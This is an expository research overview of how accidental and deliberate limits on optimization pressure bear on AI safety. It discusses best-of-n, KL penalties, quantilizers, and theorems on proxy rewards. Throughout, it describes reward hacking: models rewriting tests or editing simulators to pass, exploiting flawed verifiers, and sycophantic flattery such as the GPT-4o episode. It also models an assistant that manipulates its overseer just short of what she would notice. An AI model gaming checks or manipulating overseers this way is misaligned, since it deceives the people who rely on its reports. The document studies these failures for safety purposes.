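# Accidental and Designed Limits on Optimization as a Basis for AI Safety

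## What separates a weak optimizer from a deliberately limited one?

In AI safety, a limit on optimization is anything that keeps an AI system, or the process that trains it, from maximizing a score. Engineers design some of these limits deliberately, while others exist only because training is short, noisy or poor at finding the best-scoring behaviour. Both kinds matter because developers train AI systems on scores that stand in for what people want, and the behaviour that scores highest is often something nobody wanted. Researchers disagree about whether accidental limits contribute to safety.

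### Scores that stand in for something else

The proxy reward is the measurable score, and the true reward is how good an outcome is by the standards of the people the system serves. For a system that writes programs, the proxy might be the share of tests a program passes, and the true reward might be whether the program does its job. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls true reward an idealization because people can only approximate it in practice, for example with expert review or independently written tests.

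Reinforcement learning is a standard way to train a language model against a proxy reward. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a program that checks a sum, but in reinforcement learning from human feedback it is usually a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes reward model scores as at best correlated with the finished system's performance.

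Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers did not intend, and an exploit is a particular behaviour that does so. Lambert's examples include giving long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and repeating rare words that a reward model overrates. Wahi reports that an automatic revision of a prompt in a production system raised the pass rate for the system's written rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had introduced vocabulary that the automated judge scored highly, but the system was no more precise at its actual task of identifying defects.

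Optimization pressure is how hard a process pushes towards high proxy reward. The simplest way to adjust it is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Raising n from one to a hundred increases the pressure without changing the model.

Wahi works through a toy case with five possible outputs, in which a proxy selects the highest-scoring of n draws from a base distribution. The base distribution yields a very good output 16% of the time and a nearly worthless one 0.5% of the time, but the proxy gives the nearly worthless one its top score. With a single draw, the average true reward is 0.31. It rises to a peak of about 0.68, which Wahi's formula puts at n = 8, then falls towards 0.10 as the nearly worthless output is selected more often. By n = 100 it is about 0.29, which is worse than no selection. The shape of this curve depends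 on which output the proxy misjudges. When Wahi moved the error to the most common output, selection lowered the average true reward from the start.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and an old one Q, it is the sum, over all outputs x, of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). A model that goes from answering "yes" half the time to nine times in ten has moved 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Best-of-n can move a model at most log n − (n−1)/n nats, which is 1.2 for eight draws and 3.6 for a hundred.

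But a smaller distance can do more harm. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, one of which the proxy scores too high. Moving 0.280 nats away from that output cut the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15, while moving only 0.013 nats towards it raised the overestimate to 0.40.

### The training process and the trained model

"The optimizer" can mean either a training algorithm or the model it produces. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities for those that score high on some explicitly represented objective. A training algorithm fits this definition because it searches over parameters. The model may or may not fit it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well without searching for anything, because its designer did the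 searching, and an ordinary image classifier is similar. But a model that predicts where each of several plans would lead and picks the best is running a second search of its own.

The two searches can have different objectives. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. Training may produce an agent that heads for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until the doors changed colour. They also warn that safety properties of the training process may not carry over to the model it produces.

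Limiting training does not necessarily limit how hard the resulting model plans. A short, sloppy training run could still produce a model that plans hard, and a long, thorough one could produce a model that barely plans. A claim that a system "does not optimize very strongly" should therefore specify whether it refers to training or planning. In training, a run that ends because the money ran out is weak, while a KL penalty (a charge in the training objective for moving away from a reference model) is a deliberate limit. In planning, a model that loses track after a few steps is weak, while a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of its options, is limited by design. Best-of-n belongs with planning because it searches over finished answers without changing the model's parameters.

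### Four tests for a limit

An incidental margin is a distance from harmful behaviour that exists only because the optimizer is imperfect, and that nobody set or guarantees. A designed limit is a bound on optimization that somebody has stated, that a parameter sets, and that is meant to hold however good the optimizer becomes. Four questions sort the cases:

- Is the limit stated as a quantity?
- Does a parameter set it?
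- Does it hold when the optimizer improves?
- Does anyone check it?

Suppose two companies both run Wahi's toy system with eight draws. The first has capped n at eight and keeps a log of it, while the second uses eight because its servers can't handle more. Their outputs today are identical, with an average true reward of 0.68, so inspecting them wouldn't tell the companies apart. When computing gets cheaper, the first company still has a guarantee that an exploit the base model produces with probability p will be selected at most 8p of the time, whatever mistakes the scorer makes. The second gradually increases to a hundred draws, and its average true reward falls to 0.29.

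Wahi distinguishes the behaviours a method can represent from those its search finds. An incidental margin lies in the gap between them, so a better search shrinks it. The cap of eight draws instead reduces the set of reachable behaviours.

The third question is the hardest to pass, and some limits that look designed fail it. One is early stopping, which means ending training before the algorithm has finished fitting its data. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, class it as an ad hoc way of not optimizing too hard. The limit is stated as a number of steps and set by a parameter, but a more efficient algorithm gets further in the same number of steps. Taylor and colleagues also mention computer chess, where programmers often restrict how many moves ahead the machine looks so that people can enjoy the game. Even when this restriction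 holds, a machine that judges positions better will play more strongly at the same depth. A designed limit bounds the quantity it is stated in, but it takes a separate argument to show that this is the quantity that matters.

Wahi makes the same complaint about caps on prompt edits. One permitted edit may replace a large block of text, many small edits add up, and a single new line can greatly change a model's behaviour.

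Some limits meet only some of these criteria. Lambert distinguishes explicit regularization, which practitioners deliberately add to the training objective, from implicit regularization, a resistance to forgetting and memorization that comes from the structure of reinforcement learning. Nobody states the implicit kind as a number or sets it with a parameter. It could still survive improvements in the optimizer if it does come from the structure of the method rather than from the method's weakness.

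In an October 2025 safety review, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed with the developer Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low. METR thought the model could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not reveal. It judged this unlikely, partly from experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. Those limited capabilities provided an incidental safety margin that somebody did check. The check is useful, but it covers only one model at one date.

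### An assistant and its overseer

Suppose an assistant writes recommendations for a human overseer, who rates each one. The proxy reward is her approval, and the true reward is how well the recommendations serve her. The developers have added a rule against manipulating her, but the rule is vague because nobody has specified where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

Suppose the assistant recommends a supplier. It can set out the costs plainly. It can put the strongest reason first and a drawback last, or leave the drawback out. It can write with more confidence than the evidence supports, remind the overseer how well her last decision of this kind turned out, or hint that her superiors would dislike a delay. Each version will probably earn a slightly better rating than the one before, and it is unclear which step breaks the rule.

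Once the assistant has made its recommendation as sound as it can, it can gain further approval only through presentation. Most of the possible answers with the highest approval would therefore be both good and very persuasive, and many would be close to breaking the rule or already breaking it. Punishing clear violations removes few of these answers, and the best-scoring answer becomes one that stops just short of what the overseer would notice.

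Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that training on human preferences favours cues that are easy to learn and reliably won approval, such as an authoritative tone. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general observation that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, optimizing it often drives the others to extreme values. The overseer's freedom to make up her own mind is one of the variables that her approval rating leaves out.

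Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The new version flattered people absurdly. Lambert cites a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet and got an admiring reply. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to a DeepLearning.AI article, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the new reward had weakened the influence of other reward models. OpenAI's offline evaluations did not detect the change, and its testers had no explicit instructions to look for sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had rated it well in trials.

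Whatever had kept flattery down before the update fails the fourth test and probably the others too, because it seems to have been a balance among several reward signals, with no stated bound on flattery. The episode shows that an unwatched margin can vanish without warning. It is weaker evidence about optimization pressure, because OpenAI changed the reward, so we can't conclude that harder training on the old one would have had the same effect.

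### Mild optimization

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping. In the usual example, someone asks a powerful AI system to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer would stop once the car was painted, while a system that optimizes as hard as it can might keep adding coats, guarding the car and rechecking its sensors to make it slightly more certain that one car is pink. The example comes from *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a list of research problems in building an AI that carries out limited tasks without remaking everything within its reach. The same year, Taylor and colleagues included mild optimization among eight research areas and asked how to design systems that try as hard as necessary and no harder. One answer they considered was satisficing, which means accepting any option above a threshold.

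They also observed that many AI systems of the time were already mild because they lacked resources and capability, and that this would become harder to rely on as systems improved. More generally, they considered a safety method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on a system's inability to think of a particular strategy. On this view, imperfect training only postpones the failure, because the exploit is in the reward from the beginning and each improvement in the search makes the system more likely to find it, as the move from eight draws to a hundred does in Wahi's example.

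The opposing position is that imperfect training gives real protection. A system's behaviour depends on the training it actually went through, and no practical training run may come near the theoretical maximum of its reward. The assistant that stops at a clear and honest recommendation because its training never found the more manipulative ones treats its overseer just as well as an assistant that stops there by design. Both sides agree about that assistant as it is today. They disagree about whether the imperfections shrink as training gets stronger, and whether anyone would notice in time if they did.

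## How could weak optimization keep a system safe?

The best argument for relying on weak optimization assumes that harmful behaviour is often harder to produce than useful behaviour. An optimizer may miss an exploit because the exploit is rare, or stay away from a forbidden region because it can't control exactly where it will end up. The next two calculations illustrate these mechanisms with invented numbers.

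### A search too weak to find the exploit

Suppose a model produces a certain exploit once in a million answers, and the exploit always gets the top proxy reward when it turns up. Best-of-n then returns the exploit whenever at least one of the n draws contains it. A single draw misses it with probability 1 − p, where p is one in a million. If the draws are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of returning the exploit is

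1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For 100 draws with p = 1/1,000,000, the risk is about 0.01%. While the number of draws, n, is much smaller than 1/p, the risk is close to n × p, so ten times as many draws bring about ten times the risk, and ten thousand draws give about 1%. At a million draws the risk is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, because (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 is close to 1/e.

A hundred draws are still enough to find good answers that are fairly common. If the model writes an excellent answer 5% of the time, at least one of 100 draws is excellent with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Going from 100 draws to a million can raise that probability by only about 0.6 percentage points, but it multiplies the risk by more than 6,000.

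The risk per answer is low, but a system that handles a million requests a day with 100 draws each would return the exploit about 100 times a day. That might be tolerable if the exploit is a flattering reply, but not if it deletes a customer's records. A quantilizer caps the probability of the exploit by design, whereas best-of-n protects against it only while n is small. Real training runs show similar limits on exploration, but a single discovery matters more there because the algorithm makes whatever scored well more likely next time.

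All of this depends on the exploit being rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces three outputs 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so best-of-n selects the worst output whenever it is drawn. Average acceptability would rise from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four, but by 19 draws it would be lower than with no selection. If the worst output appeared once in a million draws instead, best-of-n could safely use thousands of draws rather than a handful.

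### An optimizer too imprecise to go near the line

The assistant that writes recommendations for an overseer can illustrate the other mechanism. Its recommendations fall on a scale from plain to manipulative, and the overseer penalizes any that pass a certain point, the enforced line. Manipulation begins 0.5 units before that point, at the true line. The overseer's approval rises all the way to the enforced line, so the assistant aims as close to that line as it can without too much risk of crossing it.

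Each of the assistant's recommendations misses its aim by a random error, which follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with standard deviation σ. Suppose the assistant chooses its aim so that 1% of its recommendations cross the enforced line. On a bell curve, 1% of results fall more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so the assistant aims 2.33σ short of the enforced line. Its aim is then 2.33σ − 0.5 short of the true line, or 2.33 − 0.5/σ standard deviations.

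With σ = 1, that distance is 1.83 standard deviations, and the assistant crosses the true line about 3.4% of the time. With σ = 0.1, it is 2.33 − 5 = −2.67 standard deviations, which means the assistant is aiming beyond the true line, and it crosses the line about 99.6% of the time.

| Noise (σ) | Aim relative to the enforced line | Aim relative to the true line | Crosses the enforced line | Crosses the true line |
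|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 short | 1.83 short | 1% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.16 short | 0.66 short | 1% | 9.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.47 short | 0.03 past | 1% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 0.23 short | 0.27 past | 1% | 99.6% |

Better control removes the margin even though the rule and the assistant's goal stay the same. The overseer objects to 1% of recommendations in every row, so she would get no warning from her own records.

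Holding the violation rate at 1% is a simplification. If approval rises steadily and each violation carries a fixed penalty, an assistant with better control would use some of that control to break the enforced rule less often. But if 1% was the best rate at σ = 1, then under the same trade-off at σ = 0.1 the assistant would still cross the true line about 97% of the time.

Noise gives this protection only when the optimizer takes its own errors into account. *On-Policy Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook at artint.info, compares two reinforcement learning algorithms that sometimes take random steps to explore. Q-learning estimates how good each action would be if the agent took no random steps afterwards. SARSA includes the random steps in its estimate, so a robot trained with it learns to stay away from the top of a staircase. In one example, SARSA rates the safer route higher when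 20% of steps are random (9.27 to 7.90), but rates the riskier route higher when 10% are (13.95 to 13.04). Q-learning rates the riskier route higher at any exploration rate, so a robot trained with it can go near the stairs even though it still takes random steps.

Chemical engineers use the margin-removing effect to save money. An article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) sums up the practice as "narrow the variance, shift the target." A bottling plant that must put at least a litre in every bottle aims a little above a litre, and a more accurate filling machine lets it aim lower. The article also describes a case where the enforced limit differs from the true one. Manufacturers test roofing shingles with accelerated trials but guarantee them for ten years on a roof, and a product that only just passes the trials might fail after five. In a factory, control engineers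 reduce the variance and a separate operations team decides whether to move the target, so someone can refuse, whereas a training algorithm does both at once.

There is also field evidence that operators with more variable results stay further from the limit. Using monthly records from American plants between 1991 and 1999, Bandyopadhyay found in *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?* that plants with more variable discharges had lower median discharges. Because this compares different plants, it is weaker evidence that a given plant would pollute more after improving its controls.

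### Why incompetence can be harmless

Both calculations begin with a system whose ordinary behaviour is mostly fine. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) turns that starting point into a general model. An agent knows exactly how its environment works and picks the policy, or rule for acting, with the highest expected proxy reward. Both the proxy and the true reward are "consequentialist", meaning they depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent reached them.

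They define two reference levels of true reward. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average that a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or what people want. A neural network with random parameters is a typical example. The primordial value, V̄, is the best average that a fully capable agent achieves when it maximizes a reward function that contains no such information.

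A humanoid robot illustrates the difference between V₀ and V̄. If a random network controls its joints, it falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images would do everything it could to produce high-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours. The random network lacks the skill to change the world that much, so V₀ is far above V̄ in the situations the paper considers. The paper places a safety threshold, V†, between the two and calls average performance below it catastrophic.

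One practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it acts at random, it is unlikely to produce a code change that anyone accepts. Its proxy reward rises when there are fewer power cuts and when its code passes simulated tests. Most cuts happen because sensors trigger protective shutdowns, so a highly capable agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This increases the proxy reward but also the risk of a severe blackout.

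This model assumes that random behaviour is safe, since V† is defined to be no higher than V₀. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that falls over, but would be less reasonable for an agent that could send random commands straight to a running grid. In the coding example, some of the safety comes from whoever reviews the code. V₀ is also an average, so a policy could count as safe while carrying a small chance of disaster.

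### How much information a safe proxy needs

Theorem 1 gives the minimum information that a proxy must carry if a full maximizer is to stay above the safety threshold. With r* for the true reward and r̂ for the proxy, it requires

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p_att) × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2)).

The left side is the mutual information between the two rewards, or the number of bits the proxy conveys about what people want. On the right, p_att measures how reachable outcomes are. Each outcome has a highest probability with which a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and p_att is the largest of these averages. Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward that goes with V̄. The KL term grows as V̄ and σ̄ approach zero, which happens when an arbitrary goal almost never leads to a good outcome.

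The two factors correspond to two demands on the designer. The designer needs a proxy that picks out a safe outcome from many bad ones. That outcome may be impossible in the actual environment, so the designer also needs the proxy to specify a second choice, a third and so on. If each outcome is possible in one environment out of a million, the agent will on average go through a million outcomes before it finds one it can reach.

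The paper also proves the bound for a simple case in which every outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0), where σ̄ can be left out of the bound. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, each outcome is reachable in one environment out of a million, and the threshold is 0.5. The KL factor is then about 4 bits, so a safe proxy needs at least 4 million bits. If people supply this information by choosing the better of two outcomes, each choice gives at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 4 million choices.

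That is a lot of work, but a large company could pay for it. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for their coding agent by assuming that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the plan must list millions or billions of outcomes. But the KL factor grows only logarithmically as safe outcomes become rarer. Making them one in a billion raises the simple bound from 4 million bits to 14 million. Safe outcomes might be rare enough to justify terabytes if we count every conceivable string of data, but most of those strings are meaningless, and a proxy needs very little information to rule them out.

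The most important assumption in Theorem 1 is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a blackout a minute longer. People's preferences are not like that, and a reward model is useful because it generalizes from examples. Theorem 2 partly relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, but the rewards of different cells remain independent. The bound keeps its form, except that p_att now measures how reachable a whole cell is.

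Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If every outcome in a cell is reachable only in the same one environment out of a million, so is the cell. But a broad cell, such as "the grid keeps running much as it does now", covers an enormous number of detailed histories, and a capable agent could bring about one of them in nearly every environment. With p_att close to 1, the minimum in the simple case drops from 4 million bits to about 4. The theorem is therefore most worrying if what people value consists of many unrelated pieces, each hard to reach. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalization to later work.

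### Goldilocks' Law

If full maximization needs more information than designers can supply, one response is to maximize less. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, describes an agent that begins with P₀, an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and moves to the mixture P that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward of P) − KL(P ‖ P₀).

λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the agent stays at P₀ and earns V₀, and as λ grows it moves further towards whatever the proxy favours. According to the theorem, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give an average true reward above V₀. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they work in the actual environment.

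The proof constructs a suitable proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding random noise. A smaller η makes the proxy less informative about the true reward. As λ increases from zero, the average true reward initially changes at a rate of η times the average variance of true reward among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough increase in pressure must raise the average true reward.

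This covers only the start of the curve. The harm at full pressure comes from Theorem 1, under which an agent that fully maximizes a proxy with too few bits ends up below V†, and therefore below V₀. Together, the theorems describe a case where limited pressure is better than either no pressure or full pressure. They combine neatly only if all uninformed policies are equally good, which the authors expect to be common. Otherwise, the limited agent can never use a policy that P₀ leaves out, however high λ is, while the agent in Theorem 1 can use any policy.

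The constructed proxy is also safer to optimize than most real ones, because its errors are random. An overseer's approval, by contrast, systematically overrates persuasive answers. The same calculation shows that, for any proxy, a little optimization pressure helps if the proxy and the true reward have a positive covariance among the starting policies, meaning that policies with higher proxy scores tend to be better. In Wahi's toy system, the covariance is about +0.10 when the proxy overrates rare outputs and about −0.03 when it overrates the most common output.

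The starting policy is another weak point. Developers of language models start with a pretrained model, which has already learned too much about the world and human preferences to be uninformed in the sense that V₀ requires. It can write working code, including harmful code. The slope calculation works for any starting mixture, so mild pressure with a suitable proxy would still improve on the pretrained model, but if that model is dangerous, the improved one may be too.

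Theorem 3 applies regardless of why λ is small, so it supports accidental limits as much as designed ones, provided that poor training acts like a small λ. The theorem doesn't establish that it does. A short or noisy training run might change some behaviours a lot and others not at all.

### Finding the right amount of pressure

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) finds a similar rise and fall without assuming independent rewards. In its model, resources are limited and the proxy omits some of the things people value. For example, people may want a recommendation system to deliver advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but its proxy includes only the first two. Total value rises at first, then falls as the system takes resources away from the other two. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, continued optimization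 makes people arbitrarily worse off if the omitted qualities can sink low enough, but it does not prove that total value always rises first.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports this pattern in practice. Best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as n, the number of sampled answers, increases. When the researchers subtracted an estimate of uncertainty from each answer's score, accuracy kept improving with larger n. An amount of optimization that suits one scorer may therefore be too high or needlessly low for another.

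Theorem 3 proves that a good level exists but gives no way to find it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a way to find it for best-of-n and related procedures. They state a theorem that average true reward either moves in one direction as pressure increases or changes direction exactly once. The four possible patterns are steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, calculates the turning point from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores.

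The theorem is too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded, non-negative true reward. Let u be an answer's rank by proxy reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and suppose its true reward is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. The average true reward under best-of-n is then n/(n+1) − n/(n+10) + n/(n+100). This rises to 0.55 at 4 draws, falls to 0.45 at 26, and rises again to 0.92 at 1,000. To guarantee that the average changes direction at most once, the theorem needs a further condition, for instance that true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Without such a condition, a developer who finds a peak can't be sure that average true reward will keep falling with more draws.

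Khalaf and colleagues tested the method with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, using a stronger reward model as the gold evaluator. They could find the best number of draws when reward hacking appeared. It was best not to optimize if the proxy always disagreed with the gold evaluator.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true reward as a formula. They conclude that developers need a principled limit, such as stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting what the model can represent. The experiments by Khalaf and colleagues don't refute this, because they located the breaking point relative to a gold evaluator, which can have blind spots too. But the same argument makes the proposed remedy difficult to apply, because a developer who doesn't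 know where the breaking point is can't tell whether a given stopping point leaves a margin.

Rare exploits make calibration even harder. Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600 answers to each prompt. If a prompt has an exploit with a base probability of one in a million, a sample of that size has only about a 1.3% chance of containing it. Developers relying on such a sample would probably see true reward still rising and conclude that they could safely draw more answers.

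## Which imperfections of current training hold reward hacking back?

A best-of-n system can miss a one-in-a-million exploit because it samples too few answers to find it. Reinforcement learning can miss rare exploits for the same reason. It also tends to leave a model close to where it started, runs for a limited number of steps, and often uses short episodes (the stretches of behaviour that earn a single reward). Each of these limits hinders some exploits, and most can also hinder good behaviour.

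### Training reinforces what the model already does

Developers usually do reinforcement learning on language models with a policy-gradient method such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model attempts a task several times, and GRPO compares the reward for each attempt, or rollout, with the group's average. It then makes the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If all the rollouts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task. GRPO can't directly reinforce an exploit until it appears in a rollout, however high it would score.

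*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which small open-weight Qwen3 models from Alibaba trained on programming exercises. The runs produced more than 19.3 million rollouts, or about 59,000 each. In a run of that size, an exploit with a fixed probability of one in a million per rollout would have about a 6% chance of appearing. An exploit with a probability of one in a thousand would appear about 59 times.

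The experiments partly support this, since hacking took over sooner when the model made more rollouts per task. But it did not always take over sooner in models that hacked more often at the start. Reordering the exercises also let Deng and colleagues train almost twice as long before half the rollouts were hacks. A developer therefore can't work out the margin from an exploit's starting frequency alone.

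Earlier training can remove the safety margin before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them edit both. A model could solve the puzzle, or cheat by changing the target number or rewriting the test to always pass. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, six never learned to cheat and got better at the arithmetic.

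The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every example that passed the test, including about 190 (1.2%) that passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but several learned to within 100 steps. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. Measuring cheating rates just before reinforcement learning would have shown almost no difference between Llama and the models that later learned to cheat.

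### EleutherAI's attempt to cause reward hacking

The research group EleutherAI ran into the limits of exploration while trying to produce reward hacking for study. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier (a program that checks submitted code), and a secure verifier shows whether the code really works. The easiest exploits only require a particular string in a comment. In a harder one, the verifier computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it passes to the submitted code, so the code can swap those inputs for ones with known answers. Hints in the problem descriptions, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, make it possible in principle to work out each flaw.

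EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models on these problems, mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. It tried single attempts, second attempts with feedback, different mixes of exploits and different training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Some of that gap did not come from hacking, because some flawed verifiers had too few tests and passed honest programs with bugs.

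The group then tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. They trained the models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B (an open-weight model from OpenAI) each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in under 5%.

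The two models were about equally able to find the exploits, so ability doesn't explain the difference. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. That could also explain the slow reinforcement learning. If the exploit types were spread evenly, each would work on only about 29 of the 750 problems, and a model that treated every problem separately would have to keep rediscovering them. The evidence is indirect, because the fine-tuned Qwen model was larger than the ones EleutherAI had trained with reinforcement learning, and the group had not yet trained GPT-OSS that way.

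Qwen models do learn to hack in other settings. Qwen2.5-3B learned to cheat at the arithmetic puzzles through reinforcement learning alone, and the Qwen3 models that Deng and colleagues trained hacked in an environment with just two loopholes. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2026 reproduction of an Anthropic experiment, in which GPT-OSS and Olmo 3 models hacked consistently. EleutherAI's result is therefore good evidence of an incidental margin for one family of models on one varied set of problems, and a developer who changed either could lose that margin.

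### Staying close to the starting model

Supervised fine-tuning can pull a model towards examples very unlike its own output. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model learns from what it has just produced. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robot task, with no KL penalty. For the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning moved the language model a smaller KL distance from its starting point and preserved more of its earlier abilities. Of four training methods compared, the two on-policy ones stayed close to the starting model whether or not they also learned from failures.

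The paper's explanation starts from a pass-or-fail reward. Discarding the model's failed answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives a distribution that always passes, and no other such distribution has a smaller KL divergence from the original. That divergence is log(1/s), where s is the original pass rate. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest always-passing policy, under mathematical conditions that large neural networks need not satisfy.

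Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly 19.9% of the time, exploits the test 0.1% of the time and otherwise fails. Discarding the failures leaves 99.5% honest solutions and 0.5% exploits, which is 1.6 nats from the original distribution. If the task is instead too hard for the model to solve honestly, but the exploit still appears 0.1% of the time, the closest distribution that always passes consists entirely of exploits and is 6.9 nats away. Staying close to the original distribution favours whichever kind of success was more common at the start, so it discourages cheating on tasks the model can already do. On tasks beyond the model's ability, exploiting the test requires a larger change but is still the closest way to always pass.

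There is also no fixed limit on how far the model can move from the reference model. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows a run of about a million episodes without a KL penalty, in which that distance rises and then fluctuates.

Closeness to the starting model also slows learning. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first trained an image classifier on data in which some classes were rare, then continued with reinforcement learning. The rarer those classes had been, the longer the classifier took to learn them. They also found that the behaviour of language models after reinforcement learning was often close to a linear approximation around the starting model, with little change in their internal features. Exploits that need new skills should therefore appear late in training, but a coding model already has the skills to edit a test file.

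Reinforcement learning often changes only a small share of a model's parameters, which also looks like a sign of restraint. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the same closeness. Shenfeld and colleagues traced it in their own runs to a 16-bit number format that rounds away small changes. With 32-bit numbers, the pattern disappeared and performance stayed the same, so the imprecision gave no protection in that case.

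### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

If reinforcement learning could only make a base model's existing behaviors more or less likely, a developer could sample the base model many times to learn in advance which exploits training might amplify. In 2025, researchers debated whether reinforcement learning is limited in this way, using correct solutions to math and coding problems as their test case. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

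*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given many. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The trained models' solutions were also ones the base model was likely to produce. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) likewise found that, after training, models lost access to correct solutions on more questions than they gained.

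The ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project replied that training had been too short. Nguyen and colleagues recount that longer runs did widen the range of problems models could solve, mainly in areas where the base model was weak. Their own experiments suggest that training on hard problems helps a model solve more of them, but that long training also makes it forget how to solve easier ones. In familiar areas these losses hide the gains, which would explain why both sides had evidence.

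Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observed those gains directly in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Some problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable early in ordinary training. When they trained only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Unlike standard GRPO, their algorithm still learns when every answer in a group fails. It makes those answers less likely, which shifts probability towards answers the model hasn't tried. An exploit could gain probability in the same way before it had appeared in a rollout.

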